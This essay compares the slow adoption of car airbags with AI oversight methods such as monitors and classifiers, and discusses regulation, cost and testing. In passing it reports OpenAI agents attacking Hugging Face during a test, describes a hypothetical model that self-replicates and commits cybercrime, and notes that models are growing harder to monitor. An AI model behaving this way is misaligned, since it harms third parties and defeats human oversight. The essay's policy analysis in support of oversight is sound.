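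Airbags also stayed useful while people argued about them, because a crash in 1984 threw an unbelted driver forward in much the same way as a crash in 1969. An AI oversight method may stop working as models change. OpenAI's Astra model, for example, was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors.

If a method has a probability *h* of becoming useless in any given year, the chance that it still works after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. When *h* is 10 percent, that chance is 73 percent after three years and 21 percent after fifteen. The 10 percent is invented, but given OpenAI's experience it doesn't look too high. A method could therefore become useless before a long dispute over adopting it is settled.

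The airbag delay is a reason to move faster on AI oversight, but not to require a method as soon as it looks promising. The first proposal would have required passive restraints by January 1972, before engineers had dealt with the danger to children. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025), a blog post, calls on governments to require "seatbelts and airbags" for AI before failures provoke a backlash like the one that froze nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. But a rule can also provoke a backlash itself, as the seat belt interlock requirement did.

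Trials can reduce that risk, and they are much quicker for AI. General Motors' airbag cars took about three years to produce 89 deployments in crashes. Anthropic tested its newer classifiers on a month of real traffic.

### Research that nobody uses yet

The airbag's history is encouraging for researchers deciding whether to work on an oversight method that no developer wants. Hardly any new cars had airbags in 1983, when all nine Supreme Court justices faulted NHTSA for not considering a rule that required them. If the airbag had existed only as a drawing, NHTSA could easily have explained why it ignored the idea. The engineering work and failed sales trial of the 1970s helped decide the case, years after General Motors had given up on airbags.

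AI developers may also need methods at short notice. OpenAI's first training pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted two weeks, which may be enough time to install an existing method but is hardly enough to invent one.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument from the history of nuclear weapons. He notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security, and he expects that rivals would likewise stay close behind the leading AI developer, leaving it little time for safety research at the end. He therefore rejects plans to put that research off until powerful AI is almost here. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews Ord's work along with 42 others that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology.

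Unused research does lose value, though. By 1975 the main suppliers had stopped work on producing airbags, and only a few suppliers were left when demand returned in the 1980s. Companies can also forget or ignore what their engineers have learned. General Motors' staff had worked on gentler passenger airbags by 1972, yet the first mass-produced airbags still killed children. Similarly, an AI monitor last tested on the models of 2025 may be little use in 2030. Research on an oversight method is more likely to be useful later if somebody keeps testing the method on new models and makes sure its known dangers aren't forgotten.

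### The weakest method that complies

NHTSA let manufacturers choose how to protect occupants, and by 1981 nearly all of them planned to use automatic belts, mostly detachable ones. A crash test could show how well such a belt worked when fastened, but not whether owners would leave it fastened.

A rule requiring AI developers to monitor their systems could fail in the same way. A developer could comply with a monitor that rarely raises an alarm, or with a good one whose alarms nobody reads. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill, in 2024. Its critics similarly argued that relying on developers to assess and report their own risks could have led to superficial compliance, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article. The law that California passed instead has the same weakness, because each developer writes the safety framework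 it has to follow.

Requiring a specific oversight method by law, as Congress eventually did with airbags, could prevent a similar delay, but it could also lock in an outdated design because oversight methods are still changing quickly. Congress acted in 1991, when the airbag was mature and half of new cars were about to have one. Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper to run by replacing their design, and a law requiring the first design would have kept the higher cost.

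Elizabeth Dole's bonus for driver's airbags was a middle course. Carmakers still overwhelmingly chose automatic belts for three years, so the bonus was too small or too awkward to use.

A regulator could instead let companies choose how to comply but ban the known ways of evading the rule's purpose. For cars, that would have meant banning belts that owners could detach. For AI, it could mean requiring that a monitor cover everything an agent does in actual use, and that an outsider regularly check a sample of what the monitor let through. A determined developer might still find another weak option, but the regulator would have ruled out the cheapest ones.

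### Do the costs fall?

*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) is one of the few essays on technology policy that use airbags as an example. It describes a pattern in which industries facing safety rules deny the harm, then say too little is known to act, then say the market will provide safety. Once a rule is in force, they find that complying costs less than they predicted. The essay predicts the same pattern from technology companies that object to rules on privacy or algorithmic transparency.

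Airbags fit the last step fairly well, since mass production lowered their price and car sales did not collapse as predicted. But the essay says engineers had shown airbags to be viable in the 1950s. Nobody could inflate one fast enough until about a decade later, so the essay makes the industry's resistance look longer and less reasonable than it was. It also says every study has refuted the idea that buyers will choose safety if they value it. Japanese manufacturers' rapid switch to airbags in the early 1990s, which no new rule required, is evidence for that idea. And although airbags became cheaper, the cost per life saved was far higher than the government had forecast, mostly because airbags saved fewer people than expected.

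Designing a monitor for AI oversight and testing it with attacks is mostly a fixed cost, so the cost per task falls as the developer's systems perform more tasks. Running the monitor uses computing power on every task, so the running cost per task falls only if engineers make the monitor more efficient, as Anthropic's engineers did.

Industry growth may do little to help each developer recover what it spends on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, summarises economic research on safety work that companies must pay for up front. When more companies share a market, each sells less and recovers less of that spending, so each has less reason to do the work. Airbag suppliers eased this problem by selling the same parts to several car makers, and companies that build AI monitors could do the same by selling to several developers.

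Lost performance is harder to spread over more users than a monetary cost. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a seat belt doesn't interfere with a car's main purpose of transporting people. A monitor that runs alongside an AI agent broadly doesn't interfere with the agent's work either, but keeping a model's reasoning readable does if that makes the model slower or less capable. Car makers fought the airbag over a few hundred dollars, and would surely have fought harder if it had also reduced a car's top speed.

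### Crash tests and AI tests

A regulator who wants to require a result rather than a device needs a test that predicts what will happen in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that car regulators have such tests and AI regulators don't. According to the paper, if a car protects people in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, physics gives good reason to expect the same at lower speeds. There is no comparable theory to predict that a model which refuses a dangerous request will still refuse it when the wording changes slightly.

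They tested this with 160 cases from AIR-Bench, a set of dangerous requests based on regulations and company policies. They wrote each case in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and layout but not the meaning, and gave them all to 11 models. Another model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percent across the 20 versions, and for one by 20 percent. The models were fairly small and most are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for the best systems of late 2026. The basic problem probably remains, because nobody has found the missing theory.

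The comparison overstates how reliable crash tests were, though. First-generation airbags passed their crash tests and then killed children in much milder crashes. Engineers understood the physics well, but the test did not represent children. NHTSA also relied on crash tests when it forecast a reduction in deaths about three times as large as the one airbags achieved. Regulators of both cars and AI need data from actual use as well as tests.

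Stanovsky and colleagues propose rules that don't depend on benchmarks. They would require human oversight and audits of the system's output for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and only clear warnings for low-risk products. A monitor fits this approach because it checks real behaviour instead of predicting it. But someone still has to measure how much the monitor misses, and small changes in wording could distort that test too.

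### Nader and the driver

Several writers on AI have borrowed from the older argument about whether to improve the car or the driver. Kroll and colleagues write that car makers used to speak of "three E's", engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering referred to roads, so none of the three concerned the design of cars. Ralph Nader drew attention to the car and to the second collision.

Kroll and colleagues think the AI industry defines safety too narrowly in a similar way. The "AUC" in *Unsafe at any AUC* is a common score for how well a system distinguishes two kinds of case. They argue that developers treat such scores as evidence of safety, although a system can score well and still do harm. Better object recognition, for example, can make surveillance more intrusive. They want people to judge the whole arrangement, including the company's incentives and what its leaders do when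 a test fails.

First-generation airbags that killed children had usually worked as designed, so checking whether they inflated on time would not have revealed the danger. An AI monitor could likewise pass every accuracy test and still achieve nothing if managers release the product despite its warnings.

*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) argues instead that seat belts and airbags were not enough to make cars truly safe until society also insisted on trained drivers, and that AI users likewise need to learn not to trust a system blindly.

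The American evidence on changing drivers' behavior is mixed. Advertising barely changed observed seat belt use, but laws with fines raised it. In 2017 belts, which people have to fasten themselves, saved more than five times as many lives as airbags. So relying on users can work very well when the action is simple and police can see whether people have done it. But checking the output of an AI system that knows more than its user is not simple, and nobody can easily see whether the user has done it.

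### Harms that are hard to count

In 1970, when the government was planning to require airbags, road crashes were killing about 1,000 Americans a week, according to Retro Report. People disagreed about the remedy, but they could count the deaths. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, and some might happen only once.

A clean record is weak evidence about such harms. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95 percent confidence). After a million clean tasks, the rate could still be three disasters per million, so a system that performs a billion tasks a year could cause up to 3,000 disasters a year. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that an accident proves a safety measure failed, but going without one doesn't prove that the measure works.

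However, national death counts could not show how well airbags would work until millions of cars had them, though they did show that there was a problem. NHTSA learned more from careful study of individual cases. Its analysts' review of about 800 deaths in 1984 corrected much of the earlier optimism. General Motors had found the danger to children in 1969 using a dummy, more than twenty years before it became a national problem.

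AI researchers can do similar work by studying near misses, such as cases in which a monitor stopped an agent, and by building tests to provoke the failure they fear. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using simulations and adversarial tests as evidence for policy, instead of waiting for observed harm.

This is only a partial answer if the harm is irreversible. Manufacturers made airbags less powerful only after the early ones had killed dozens of people. Learning this way was terrible, but it worked because each accident was small compared with the number of cars on the road. Nobody could correct an AI system in the same way after an accident on a much larger scale.

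### Who gets the protection

An airbag protected the driver who paid for it. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers will pay something for their own safety, so the market gives a company some reason to prevent the first kind. Nearly all the pressure to prevent the second kind has to come from liability or regulation. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Seven months after he published that example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

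This difference matters most for the 1990s, when airbags spread faster than the law required. Chrysler could advertise that its airbags had saved two drivers. Mashaw and Harfst describe the star ratings from NHTSA's crash tests, which buyers could use to compare cars. An AI developer that prevents an attack on another company has much less to advertise. Bommasani and colleagues add that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. Pollution controls, which also protect people other than the buyer, may be a closer comparison than airbags.

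Some AI oversight does protect the buyer. A company that lets an agent work on its files will want a monitor that stops the agent from deleting them, and the same monitor may also catch the agent attacking someone else. Developers are likely to adopt this kind of oversight first.

AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* suggests relying on rewards, such as tax credits for safety research and government purchases of systems that have passed safety checks. It says that American AI needs a "Volvo moment", after the carmaker that recognized that buyers cared about safety. The government tried this kind of purchasing when it ordered Ford Tempos with airbags for its own fleet. The order got Ford to build them and helped keep the technology from being abandoned, but very few members of the public bought one. Rewards would have to be larger for AI oversight that protects people other than the buyer,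 since buyers would be even less willing to pay for it.

Trout puts more hope in insurers. He suggests requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, preferably from an insurer they jointly own. Such an insurer would have good reason to pay for safety research that helps them all. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund his research.

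He cites the airbag as a case in which insurers developed or set a standard for a safety technology and then lobbied to make it compulsory. But suppliers and car makers developed the airbag, while insurers tested it, publicised it and went to court. The airbag is therefore better evidence that insurers can preserve a rule than that they can produce a new technology.

### Methods that never became standard

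The fifteen-year figure comes from a device that eventually became standard. Many safety measures may work but never become standard, so anyone who studies only the successes will underestimate the obstacles.

Two devices used to meet Standard 208, the ignition interlock and the automatic belt, failed. Both increased belt use, at least at first, but drivers had to deal with them on every trip, while an airbag stayed out of sight until a crash. This suggests that an oversight method is more likely to last if users rarely notice it, though three devices are too few to establish a general rule.

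Comparisons with a wider range of technologies are also imprecise. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, says that safety practices for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature. That suggests the airbag's delay was typical, but it doesn't show how likely a particular safety method is to be adopted at all.

Hatz argues that historical comparisons between very different technologies can still supply useful concepts and warn against approaches that failed. The airbag's history shows how a long lead time gives opponents a chance to fight a rule, and how a rule can lose its purpose when companies comply in the cheapest way. But it is a poor basis for predicting how long developers will resist a particular AI oversight method. For that, researchers would need a list of safety measures that engineers had shown to work, chosen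 without regard to whether they were later adopted.
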